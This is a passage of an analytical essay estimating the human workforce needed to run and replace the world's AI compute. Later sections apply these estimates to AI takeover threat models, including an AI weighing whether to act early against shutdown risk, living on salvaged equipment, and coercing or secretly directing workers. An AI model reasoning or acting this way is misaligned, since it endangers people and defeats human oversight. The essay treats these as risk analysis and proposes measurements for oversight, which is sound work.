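
He also makes a rough estimate based on the United States. He starts with 400 million Americans, adds 100 million people abroad to account for US imports, and adds another 100 million to supply those people, for a total of 600 million. The actual US population is closer to 340 million, so the same proportions give about 510 million.

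Quiggin's argument shows that these populations are large enough, but it doesn't show that a smaller one would fail. One of his readers guesses that automation and small-scale factories could support an advanced society of 500,000 to a million people, but gives no calculation.

All these estimates are best treated as rough upper limits for a society that needs only compute and power, because it could do without airlines, most cars, fashion, advertising and most banking. A reader of Farrell's post similarly argues that doctors on an isolated spaceship could forget any disease that wasn't on board at launch, and that the crew wouldn't need the full US legal code.

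Stross's main objection is that a complex society can't be simplified. In the longer extract at Equitable Growth, he argues that it depends on thousands of skilled specialties and efficient deliveries, and that modern cars and phones have become too complex for an ordinary mechanic to fix. This is a strong argument against making today's products with a much smaller workforce, but a weaker one against dropping some products entirely. Dropping a product may not remove the need for its suppliers, though, because the foundries that cast blades for jet engines also cast them for gas turbines. Chips would be the hardest case because they are among the most complex products.

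Stross's figures are for whole populations, so they aren't directly comparable with a core workforce. His lower figure, 100 million people, would include 44 million workers at 44% employment. If *s* is 0.7, about 26 million of those workers would be free for work other than supporting people. Stross was asking about all of modern technology, so a count of core AI workers below 26 million is compatible with his lower figure.

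### Months and generations

A society can live partly on its existing supplies for a few months. Stores and warehouses hold food, and farms can postpone planting if the season allows. If most people had died, the survivors would have far more food within reach than they could eat. The world stores roughly 900 million tonnes of grain, and a person living on grain alone needs about a quarter of a tonne a year. Ten million survivors would need about 2.5 million tonnes a year, so most of the grain would spoil before they could eat it.

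Transporting and cooking food still takes labor, but not much. Two café staff were enough to feed the grid operators isolated in New York, although other people delivered the food.

Screening, dental checkups and many operations can wait, but insulin and dialysis can't. Closing schools releases teachers for a while, but somebody still has to look after young children, and if their parents do it, the core workforce may lose more people than it gains.

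A permanent society has to raise its own workers, which limits *e*. If people study until 22, work for 40 years and live to 80, at most half the population can be working at any time. Quiggin suggests counting everyone from 25 to 70 as working age, which would raise the limit to 56%. Illness and caring for children would keep the real share below either figure.

Cutting schools frees few workers compared with the training problems it causes later. Reducing education workers from 25 to 5 per 1,000 people would immediately free about 4.5% of all workers. After about 15 years, most new adults would have missed much of their education, and the society would have to teach them to read technical manuals before it could train them as electricians or nurses.

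The group would also need enough women of childbearing age willing to have about two children each. Most line workers, reactor operators and repair technicians today are men, so a population of only the current core workers couldn't replace itself.

Even a population that replaced itself might have too few young people to choose from. In the society of 3,900 people with 1,000 core workers, about 49 people would reach working age each year. They would have to include the society's future surgeons, farmers and chip engineers, and some of them would want other jobs.

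## Adding up the total workforce

Running today's stock of AI chips and replacing them indefinitely would take roughly 140,000 to 1.3 million workers, if people could staff AI's share of each mine, grid and factory separately. The industries AI depends on now employ tens of millions of people in total. The totals in the tables below are new calculations from the staffing rates for each layer, not published counts.

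### Existing guesses

Nobody seems to have published a fuller count since Cotra asked for one. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Neither of them gave a calculation, and Lee replied only "Yeah." He had said earlier that he didn't know whether AI would need "millions or tens or hundreds of millions" of people even if robots did most of the physical work.

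*Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the 67 million people who worked in energy in 2022, including 32 million in fossil fuels. It assumes an AI would need about 100 kilowatt-hours per hard task. The world's electricity would then allow fewer than a billion such tasks a day, or about 26 for each fossil fuel worker. This ratio is part of an argument about whether AI could take over running the economy, and the post doesn't estimate how many people AI needs. Its energy figure is also out of date, since the IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year.

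The number of energy workers had risen to 76 million by 2024, about 2% of the world's workforce, according to the IEA. Many of them make vehicles or improve the efficiency of buildings. Power Peak Digest reports that the agency counts 22.6 million workers in electricity, and another 18.6 million work in fuel supply. These two groups total about 41 million people, which would match Cotra's guess if AI needed all of them.

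In proportion to its 0.5% of the world's electricity, AI would need only about 108,000 electricity workers and 24,000 fuel workers.

### One campus for a year

A 1 GW campus would be larger than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 0.6 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists several planned campuses larger than 1 GW, including two with on-site gas: 2 GW in Shackelford County, Texas, and 2.2 GW in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle's promised jobs work out to 0.8 workers per megawatt in Texas and 0.7 in New Mexico, and its New Mexico agreements require 0.35. All three figures fall within the range forecast for Abilene, although the promises may include power plant crews.

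Suppose the campus has to run for one year on stored parts, with everybody working normal hours. The last term of the headcount formula, which covers making replacements, is then zero. The IEA finds that a data center with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so the table allows for 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines.

| Workers for 1 GW | Gas turbines | Reactor | Solar with batteries |
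|---|---|---|---|
| Data halls | 330 to 940 | 330 to 940 | 330 to 940 |
| Power plant | 55 to 185 | 585 to 845 | 210 to 1,400 |
| Balancing supply and demand on site | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Fuel supply | 290 to 1,750 | 0 | 0 |
| Fiber link | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
| Visiting specialists (a guess) | 20 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 20 to 100 |
| Core workforce | 700 to 3,000 | 940 to 1,910 | 565 to 2,465 |
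| Support workers | 140 to 2,100 | 190 to 1,340 | 115 to 1,725 |
| Total | 840 to 5,100 | 1,130 to 3,250 | 680 to 4,190 |

Gas turbines have the smallest crew on site, but the campus can't store a year's gas, so people have to keep the wells and pipeline working. The low fuel figure assumes that other customers use less gas and drilling can stop. A freshly refueled reactor needs no fuel workers that year, but the campus would still need backup power in case the reactor shuts down unexpectedly.

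The support multiplier here ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. The lower value is halfway between two guesses: 0.1 for a few months and 0.3 for a lean permanent society.

Longer hours would reduce the core workforce further. If people worked an average of 54 hours a week instead of 40, the same work would take 26% fewer people, and the lowest count for the gas-powered campus would fall from 700 to about 520.

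### A national fleet for five years

Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States, but other American companies also own chips, so 20 GW is a reasonable assumption for the US share of the world's 30 GW. Modern Power Systems reports an estimate of only about 5 GW for the United States, but that estimate probably predates most of the chips in the 30 GW.

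The next table assumes that this fleet runs on gas for five years. The low column uses efficient combined-cycle plants and US productivity in the gas industry. The high column uses simple turbines and the world's average productivity. Both columns count gas-field and grid workers in proportion to the electricity AI uses.

| Workers for 20 GW | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Data halls | 6,600 | 18,800 |
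| Gas power plants | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Gas supply | 3,700 | 20,700 |
| Grid | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| Long-distance fiber | 100 | 1,000 |
| Making parts and urgent replacements | 1,800 | 6,500 |
| Core workforce | 14,300 | 54,500 |
| Support workers | 4,300 | 54,500 |
| Total | 18,600 | 109,000 |

The parts row is based on factories making cooling, electrical and backup equipment at 10% to 25% of their normal output. The high figure also includes new hot-section parts for the turbines. In the low case, mechanics take those parts from storage or from turbines that nobody else needs. The support multiplier ranges from 0.3 to 1, and the upper value allows for the foreign workers who make goods that Americans import.

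Nobody makes new AI chips in this case, so the fleet shrinks. If chips fail at a steady rate, 37% would still work after five years with an average life of five years, and 78% with an average life of 20 years. The workforce would shrink more slowly, because with no recruits, retirement would remove about an eighth of it over the same period.

### The world's compute base indefinitely

Keeping the total at 30 GW also requires labor to make chips and to replace cooling, electrical and power equipment on schedule. The workforce must also include trainees and their teachers, who make up about an eighth of it if a typical job takes two years to learn.

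| Workers for 30 GW | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data halls | 10,000 | 18,000 | 28,000 |
| Gas power plants | 1,400 | 2,500 | 3,800 |
| Gas supply | 5,600 | 15,500 | 31,000 |
| Grid | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,400 |
| Land fiber and subsea cables | 900 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Making cooling, electrical and power equipment | 17,000 | 34,000 | 68,000 |
| Making chips and servers | 60,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
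| Trainees and trainers | 12,100 | 24,500 | 47,900 |
| Core workforce | 108,700 | 220,500 | 431,100 |
| Support workers | 32,600 | 154,400 | 862,200 |
| Total workers | 141,300 | 374,900 | 1,293,300 |

The low, middle and high columns use chip lives of 20, 10 and five years and support multipliers of 0.3, 0.7 and 2. If 44% of people work, the total population would be about 320,000 in the low case, 850,000 in the middle case and 2.9 million in the high case. The table leaves out rebuilding the data centers, which would add about 3,600 workers if the buildings cost $1 billion per gigawatt, excluding equipment, and last 50 years.

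Chips and servers account for more than half of the middle total before trainees and support workers are added, so the total depends heavily on their assumed cost. That cost is $10,000 per chip, which covers making the chip and its share of the server and network but excludes profits. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, and that memory made up 63% of spending by the end of the period it studied. Spread over roughly 8 million chips, the $52 billion comes to $6,500 each. This includes the profits of memory makers and other suppliers but excludes the server, so $10,000 is plausible.

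The figures for power plants and the grid use US staffing rates, and a rough check supports them. The US electric power industry employs about 90 people per terawatt-hour. At that rate, AI's 155 terawatt-hours would take about 14,000 people, close to the sum of the middle figures for the plants, the grid and replacement turbines. The world average is higher, at about 700 people per terawatt-hour, partly because the IEA's count includes people who build and equip new plants.

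The low figure for data halls may be close to the minimum for today's number of sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the remaining compute is in sites of the same average size, there are about 195 sites in total. Staffing ten posts at each site, for guards, electricians, mechanics and a control desk, would take about 9,400 people on normal rotation. Moving the chips to two dozen giant campuses would cut the number of posts by nearly 90%.

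### Shares and whole facilities

Counting only AI's share of a workforce works well when an industry consists of many similar units. A gas field with a thousand wells can close 900 of them and lay off most of its crews. The method works badly for a refinery. Testing and running the backup generators for 30 GW of data centers would take about 25 days of an average US refinery's diesel output each year. That is 7% of the year's output, which corresponds to 34 of the refinery's 500 employees. But 34 people can fill only about seven posts around the clock, and the refinery may need 40 posts filled to run at all.

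The table compares AI's share with the smallest workable crew for a few such facilities. The second column covers only the output needed to maintain 30 GW.

| Facility | AI's share of staff | Smallest crew | Staff today |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electrical steel maker | 7 | Unknown | 1,500 |
| Memphis transformer factory | 27 | 50 | 400 |
| Average US refinery | 34 | 190, without mechanics | 500 |
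| TSMC | 1,400 to 5,500 | 4,000, for one fab | 91,000 |

AI's share also varies between the steps of making a chip. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, measured by value, but only about 12% of the advanced processor output. Nearly all the packaging workers therefore already work on AI chips, while most workers in the processor fabs make chips for phones and computers.

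Published figures for AI's share of TSMC's capacity differ. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on AI investment, puts Nvidia alone at 20%, while Epoch AI puts four chip designers together at 12%. The essay is probably measuring something else, such as revenue. A rough calculation that assumed ten chips per wafer put AI's share of TSMC's advanced wafers at a quarter, which now looks too high. Epoch AI's share implies about 22 chips per wafer, so replacing failed chips would take about half as many processor wafers as that calculation suggested. The estimate of chip workers doesn't change, because it is based on cost.

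The opposite method counts everyone in the industries that AI uses, on the grounds that those industries all have to stay open. In the United States, the electric power industry, tree crews, fuel producers, pipelines and refineries employ nearly 1 million people. The main companies in the chip supply chain employ another 550,000, or over 1.1 million including Foxconn. Most US data centers could therefore depend on 1.5 to 2.1 million people, not including the makers of other equipment or the power workers in Taiwan and South Korea who supply the chip factories.

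Applying the same method to the whole world gives the 41 million electricity and fuel workers, plus the chip companies' employees. This total is higher than the number of people AI needs, because it includes workers on grids that no AI data center depends on, such as Madagascar's. It also leaves out most of the world's metal, chemical and shipping workers.

The right way to count the workforce depends on what happens to the utilities' other customers. If they all remain and the grid can't be divided, utilities have to serve everyone to keep the data centers running. IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts all data centers at around 1.5% of the world's electricity use, so they account for little of a typical grid's work. If the other customers left or could be cut off, crews could abandon most lines, wells and power plants. The workforce for those layers would then be close to AI's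 share, and the workforce would exceed that share mainly in factories that can't shrink.

AI's growth will bring the two counts of power workers closer together. Our World in Data describes a scenario in which data centers use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and AI accounts for half of that, or 1.5%. That would be three times AI's share today. The proportional count of power workers would triple if productivity stayed the same, while the count of everyone who works on the grid would barely change.

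### What changes the total most

Counting whole industries instead of only AI's share of them raises the total from hundreds of thousands of workers to tens of millions, a bigger effect than any other choice has. The next table counts only AI's share and changes one assumption at a time in the middle case for 30 GW. Each total includes support workers.

| Change to the middle case | Total workers |
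|---|---|
| No change | 375,000 |
| Only five years, with no new chips or trainees | 86,000 |
| Chips last 20 years | 260,000 |
| Chips last five years | 604,000 |
| Support multiplier of 0.3 | 287,000 |
| Support multiplier of 2 | 662,000 |
| Solar and batteries instead of gas | 412,000 |
| Coal instead of gas, at the world's average productivity | 460,000 |
| Electricity at the world's average staffing | 555,000 |
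| 50 extra people at each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers | 863,000 |
| 1.9 GW instead of 30 GW | 112,000 |

The total depends heavily on the time horizon because most of the permanent workforce makes replacements. The five-year total assumes a quarter of the normal work on cooling, electrical and power equipment. Without chip production, the people who run and repair the equipment become the largest group, and automating their jobs would reduce the total by a larger share.

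Minimum factory size could matter even more, and it has the weakest evidence. The figure of 50 extra people per supplier is only an illustration. Many suppliers sell office furniture or software that a small production line could do without, but others may be the only source of a mirror coating or a valve.

Shrinking the fleet would cut the workforce by a smaller proportion. Keeping only OpenAI's 1.9 GW would cut the fleet by 94% but the workforce by only 70%, because chip production would still need about 54,000 people. The workforce would fall even less if other factories also had minimum crews.

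Choosing among gas, solar and coal changes the permanent total by less than a quarter. Solar power needs no fuel workers, but supplying AI's average load would take about 85 gigawatts of panels and 280 gigawatt-hours of batteries. If panels cost $1 million per megawatt and last 30 years, and batteries cost $150 per kilowatt-hour and last 15, replacing them would take about 34,000 workers, more than twice the middle estimate for gas supply. Solar therefore saves labor over a year but not over a century, unless the panels last much longer or become much cheaper to make.

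## Whether an AI could do without most of humanity

Today's AI systems would soon stop if everyone died, but they don't need most of the people now alive. The middle estimate is that running and replacing the whole compute base indefinitely would take 375,000 workers, or about 850,000 people including their families, which is about one person in 10,000. This assumes that the right people survive and that nobody else needs the grid or the factories.

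### The argument from dependence

AI Impacts was answering the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. It argued that AI depends on people to run power plants, make spare parts and replace chips, so an AI that killed them would destroy what keeps it running. By this reasoning, an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would have no reason to kill everyone until it could do their work.

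A very capable AI could learn the work, but AI Impacts argues that its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. If it practiced first, people would probably notice, because an AI running its own grid or chip factory is easier to spot than one hiding its intentions. The AI could also enslave or persuade the experts it needs, but AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than persuading a small, chosen group, because the experts live all over the world.

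The headcounts support this argument for the first few days and again after several decades. If every grid and power plant worker vanished, widespread blackouts would follow within hours to a few days, and most of the 30 GW would shut down. Over several decades the chips would wear out, and making new ones takes perhaps 54,000 people even with the smallest workable crews. The argument is weakest for the years in between, when a few machines could keep running on existing equipment.

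It also assumes a competent AI. Readers discussed the post on the forum LessWrong under the title *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One reader imagined a weaker system that seizes data centers and power without thinking ahead, does terrible damage, and later has nobody left to maintain it. Another argued that any AI able to kill everyone at once would first have made itself independent of humans. In that case, people could use an AI's dependence on them to judge roughly when to worry, but it wouldn't protect them.

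Waiting has risks for the AI too, because people might shut it down or build a rival. In online debates about AI takeover, some people point out that an AI could attack before it had a chip factory, as long as it was confident of building one before its chips ran out. If waiting carried a 40% chance of being shut down and acting early carried a 30% chance of failing to rebuild, an AI that cared only about surviving would act early. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and AI Impacts considers only the risk of acting.

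### Living on what is left

Another reply in those debates is that an AI that outlived humanity would inherit all the world's equipment, with nobody competing for it, and would need only one working site to start from. It could store energy beforehand, build a data center beside its own power plant, and disconnect other customers in an orderly way instead of letting the grid crash.

Supporters of this view list nuclear, hydro and solar plants as power sources, along with the small nuclear batteries that power spacecraft. Without staff, a reactor would probably run for only days or weeks, and a dam for weeks or months. The nuclear batteries are too weak, since the type on NASA's latest Mars rovers gives about 110 watts. An AI chip draws about 700, according to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), so each chip would need six or seven batteries. Solar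 panels are much more promising because the world has more than 2 terawatts of them and they can work for decades.

The supply of chips depends on how many the AI tries to run at once. It could switch most of them off and use them as spares. If a share *f* of the running chips fails each year, and a share *d* of the stored ones spoils, the spares last

```
years = ln(1 + d × stored / (f × running)) / d
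```

This table starts with 20 million chips and assumes that 2% of stored chips spoil each year, which is a guess:

| Share of chips kept running | Spares last, if running chips average 20 years | Spares last, if they average 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 76 years | 32 years |
| 1% | 185 years | 119 years |

The blogger Goedecke notes that owners often replace chips that still work, so retired chips would add to the supply. Other parts might run out sooner, since power supplies and inverters contain components that age in storage. Somebody would also have to keep the warehouses dry.

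One percent of the compute base is 200,000 chips, which would draw about 300 MW, roughly a sixth of OpenAI's data center capacity at the end of 2025. Supplying that power would take 1.4 GW of solar panels plus batteries. Scaling down the estimate for a 1 GW solar campus gives 170 to 740 core workers. At four hours per chip, replacing 10,000 failed chips a year would take about 22 technicians, and other people would have to fetch and test salvaged parts, so a reasonable range is 200 to 800 core workers. With a support multiplier of 0.7 to 2, the whole population would be about 800 to 5,500.

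Shrinking and salvaging therefore cut the workforce far more than today's automation does. But the AI gives up 99% of its computing power and any prospect of growth, and it still has to learn to make chips eventually. A community of a few thousand would also struggle to staff a hospital or replace its specialists.

### One chip and two robots

The most extreme version of the salvage reply needs no people. Suppose everyone dies, leaving a solar panel, two remotely operated robots and one chip running an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The robots build more robots from salvaged parts, and each time they salvage another chip and panel, the AI makes another copy of itself. The person who proposed this accepted that the AI would need a long time to restart chip production, but thought it would have all the time it needed.

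Solar panels and a battery could plausibly power a chip. A chip with its share of a server might need 1 kilowatt. At a capacity factor of 23%, that takes 4.3 kilowatts of solar panels, or about 11 ordinary ones, and a 60-kilowatt-hour electric car battery would run the chip for two and a half days without sun.

The idea that one chip would be enough is less plausible. A trillion-parameter model that fills 2 terabytes needs 25 H100 chips, because each holds 80 gigabytes. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size would cut this to seven. The thought experiment therefore assumes somebody has found a much more compact kind of AI.

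Robot reliability matters even more. Suppose either robot can repair the other in a day on average, but if both break down at once, nobody is left to fix them:

| Each robot breaks down, on average | Average time until both are broken |
|---|---|
| Once a week | 5 weeks |
| Once a month | 16 months |
| Once every three months | 11 years |

These times assume that the right spare part is always available. Starting with 20 robots instead of two would make a total breakdown much less likely, so the plan depends on making more robots quickly in the first few weeks.

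A critic in the same debate objected that the grid would collapse within days and leave the AI without power. When the proposer pointed out that the panels were off the grid, the critic conceded that the AI could then rebuild its supply chains, though painfully and slowly. The concession is reasonable for a small AI with reliable robots. It doesn't apply to today's data centers, because most large ones take at least some of their power from a grid.

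### A few months of upkeep

Some people think the AI would need its old infrastructure only briefly. They argue that by the time an AI could kill everyone, AI software would be improving so fast that the AI would be weeks or months away from designing good robots or tiny self-copying machines. Critics answer that the AI would need enough robots to run chip factories and all their suppliers, a much larger task than designing one good robot.

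How long this takes depends on how fast robot production grows. A fleet of 10,000 robots would have to double about 4.5 times to match the 220,500 core workers in the middle estimate, if one robot replaces one person. That would take four and a half years if the fleet doubled every year, as in an example Cotra gave Lee, and 13 months if it doubled every three months. It would take "a few months" only if the fleet doubled about every month. Better software could speed up robot design, but factories would still have to cast, machine and assemble the robots.

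A smaller fleet would need far fewer robots. A 1 GW campus running on gas for a year needs 700 to 3,000 core workers, so 10,000 capable robots would be more than enough to run one.

The AI could also keep people at work until robots could replace them. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that an AI could use human infrastructure for as long as it needed to develop something better. For example, it could use existing robots to build new robot factories. This reply is stronger than the others because it doesn't require any machine to run unattended, but the AI would still need people until then.

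### Some people, most people, willing people

People who argue that AI depends on humanity often conflate three claims. There is good evidence for the first, that AI needs some people today, but none of the headcounts suggests the second, that it needs most of humanity. The third, that the people it needs must be willing, is the hardest to judge.

Even the entire workforce of the industries that supply power and chips is far smaller than half of humanity. The world's electricity and fuel workers and the employees of the main chip companies total about 42 million people. If each of them needs two support workers and 44% of people work, the total population required is about 290 million, or 3.5% of humanity. For AI to need half of humanity, each of the 42 million would have to need about 42 support workers. Charles Stross's upper figure for maintaining all of modern technology is a billion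 people, an eighth of the world's population.

With a support multiplier of 2, the 220,500 core workers would belong to a society of 1.5 million people, of whom only 15% work directly on AI's equipment and supplies. An AI that depended on those workers would also have to keep farms, clinics and schools running. It would therefore depend on many more people than the core workers, but still only 0.02% of humanity.

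These figures assume that somebody chooses who survives. If 40% of people died at random, every crew would lose about 40% of its members, and the rest could supply the same hours by working 67-hour weeks. But of 1,000 essential skills with three practitioners each, about 64 would lose all three, or about 730 if 90% of people died. An AI that couldn't control who died might therefore need most people to live, even though it needed the labor of very few.

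An AI might also spare people for other reasons. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if AIs with goals their developers never intended took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. It calls these estimates very speculative. One reason it gives for fewer deaths is that an AI might want human allies for a transitional period. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, but would need its own robots to rule a world without people.

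The argument that an AI would need willing workers rests on tacit knowledge. In the blog post *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that an AI will depend on human chip workers for at least 10 to 20 years and that nobody can extract such knowledge from people who refuse to cooperate. The post's example is Samsung, which uses the same ASML machines as TSMC, but only about half the chips from its 3-nanometer process work, compared with more than 90% at TSMC. These yields are hard to verify because companies rarely publish them. If they are right, they show that even a rival with money and experts struggles to copy the knowledge, but not that frightened or deceived engineers would stop using it.

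Forced workers have sometimes done skilled work well and sometimes sabotaged it. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team designed a successful bomber while imprisoned. Concentration camp prisoners who assembled German V-2 rockets sabotaged some of them, despite the threat of execution. In a chip supply chain of 54,000 people, one saboteur per thousand would mean 54 saboteurs. A contaminated chemical or a wrong machine setting can spoil months of work.

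Workers might also cooperate because they don't know they are working for an AI. In her January post, Cotra notes that an AI could manipulate or coerce people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret. A power plant mechanic who gets paid and receives ordinary work orders has little reason to ask who wrote them. Hiding the AI's role would be much harder after a disaster that everyone blames on it than while the economy works normally.

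### A million workers or a thousand

Cotra and Lee disagree about how small the number could get. Cotra wants to know whether an AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because at the low end a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The estimates for each layer suggest what workforces of those sizes could do:

| Workers, including support | A workforce of about that size | What it could keep running |
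|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | US power, fuel and refining | 30 GW indefinitely, except in the worst case |
| 100,000 | TSMC | 30 GW for five years, with no new chips |
| 10,000 | Con Edison's union members in 2012 | At least one 1 GW campus for a year |
| 1,000 | One large nuclear plant | 300 MW on salvaged parts, if all goes well |

To control a million workers, an AI would need something like a government, with courts, police and a food supply, and many people would have chances to resist. If it needed only a thousand, they could all belong to one company, militia or religious movement. Governments would need to watch for different things in each case. A general strike might be enough to stop an AI that needs a million workers, but one that needs a thousand could replace strikers with recruits from anywhere in the world.

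Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands. He lists jobs that are hard for robots and spread across the planet, such as mining, logging, climbing poles to replace fiber and crawling under buildings to connect it. The number of people then depends more on the number of places than on the amount of work. If the AI's supply chain has 10,000 sites and each needs one person on hand at all hours, that takes 48,000 people, even if robots do 99% of the work. Traveling crews that each covered ten sites would cut this by 90%, but repairs would take longer.

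His argument is strongest for an AI that keeps making new equipment. An AI that relied on salvage could strip copper from empty buildings and close the mines. Cotra was also picturing millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining odd jobs, rather than a thousand people on their own.

Lee adds that if a society needed only a thousand bodies, an AI could manage with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. If he is right, the period in which an AI still needs people, but only about a thousand, could be short. Governments that waited for the number of people needed to fall that far might have little time left to respond.

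### What robots change in 2026

Cotra believes companies are now making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which aren't very useful yet. She suspects their software limits them more than their bodies do. Lee thinks their hands are far less capable than human ones and wear out too quickly. According to a reader's comment at Understanding AI, he wrote in his newsletter that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers.

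A robot reduces the count only if it does more work than people spend repairing it:

```
workers replaced = (robot hours × speed − repair hours) / 35.2
```

A worker actually covers 35.2 hours a week. A robot that works 100 hours a week at a third of human speed does about 33 hours of human work. If it needs five hours of human repair a week, it replaces 0.8 workers, but if it needs 30, it replaces only 0.1. Robots that could repair each other would change these figures sharply.

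Even if each robot replaced one worker, a fleet of 20,000 humanoids would replace only 9% of the core workforce in the middle estimate. Their effect today is probably close to zero. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that getting machines to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. Lee makes a similar point about the sidewalk delivery robots he saw six years ago, which already worked well but still aren't everywhere.

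Specialized machines could reduce the number of workers needed before humanoid robots do. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and then expand production. That would lower the number of workers per gigawatt, but might not lower the total number of workers.

Two readers of Lee's newsletter suggested rules to keep robots dependent on humans. One would ban robots with human-level dexterity. The other would let repair robots work only under an on-site operator, who could control up to ten. If each robot did one person's work, the second rule would still let the core workforce shrink by about 90%. It would also be hard to enforce, because it is harder for inspectors to spot a hidden wireless connection than to judge a robot's dexterity.

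### What to measure each year

Cotra wants yearly figures on the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made, and the share of physical work at TSMC and in power production that is already automated. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, and especially their cost and ease of repair. He treats humanoids as the main warning sign, while Cotra would count any kind of automation.

Several other measurements would show more directly whether AI needs fewer people:

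| Yearly measurement | Latest value | Sign of a falling count |
|---|---|---|
| Workers per megawatt at large AI data centers, with contractors | 0.33 to 0.94 (forecasts for Abilene) | Below 0.1 |
| TSMC technicians compared with output | About 25,000, up 2% in 2025 | Fewer technicians for more wafers, with no rise at contractors |
| Human repair time per 100 hours of robot work | Unknown | Below 5 hours |
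| Longest time a large data center runs with nobody inside | Unknown | Months, including repairs |
| Suppliers that are the only source of an essential chip-making part | Unknown | Fewer each year |
| Share of AI power from on-site solar and batteries | Probably small | Rising quickly |

The total number of workers can rise even as these measurements improve. If AI's power use doubles in a year and the number of workers per gigawatt falls by 20%, the total grows by 60%. Anyone tracking this number should publish two figures, one for the actual fleet and one for a fixed 30 GW. The second would show whether machines are replacing people, which the industry's growth could otherwise hide.

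Payrolls can overstate how many people the machines need, so a drill would give better evidence. An operator could run one data hall for a month using only robots and remote control, and record each fault that needed a person on site. Repeating the drill every year in the same kind of hall would show how quickly the list of faults was shrinking.
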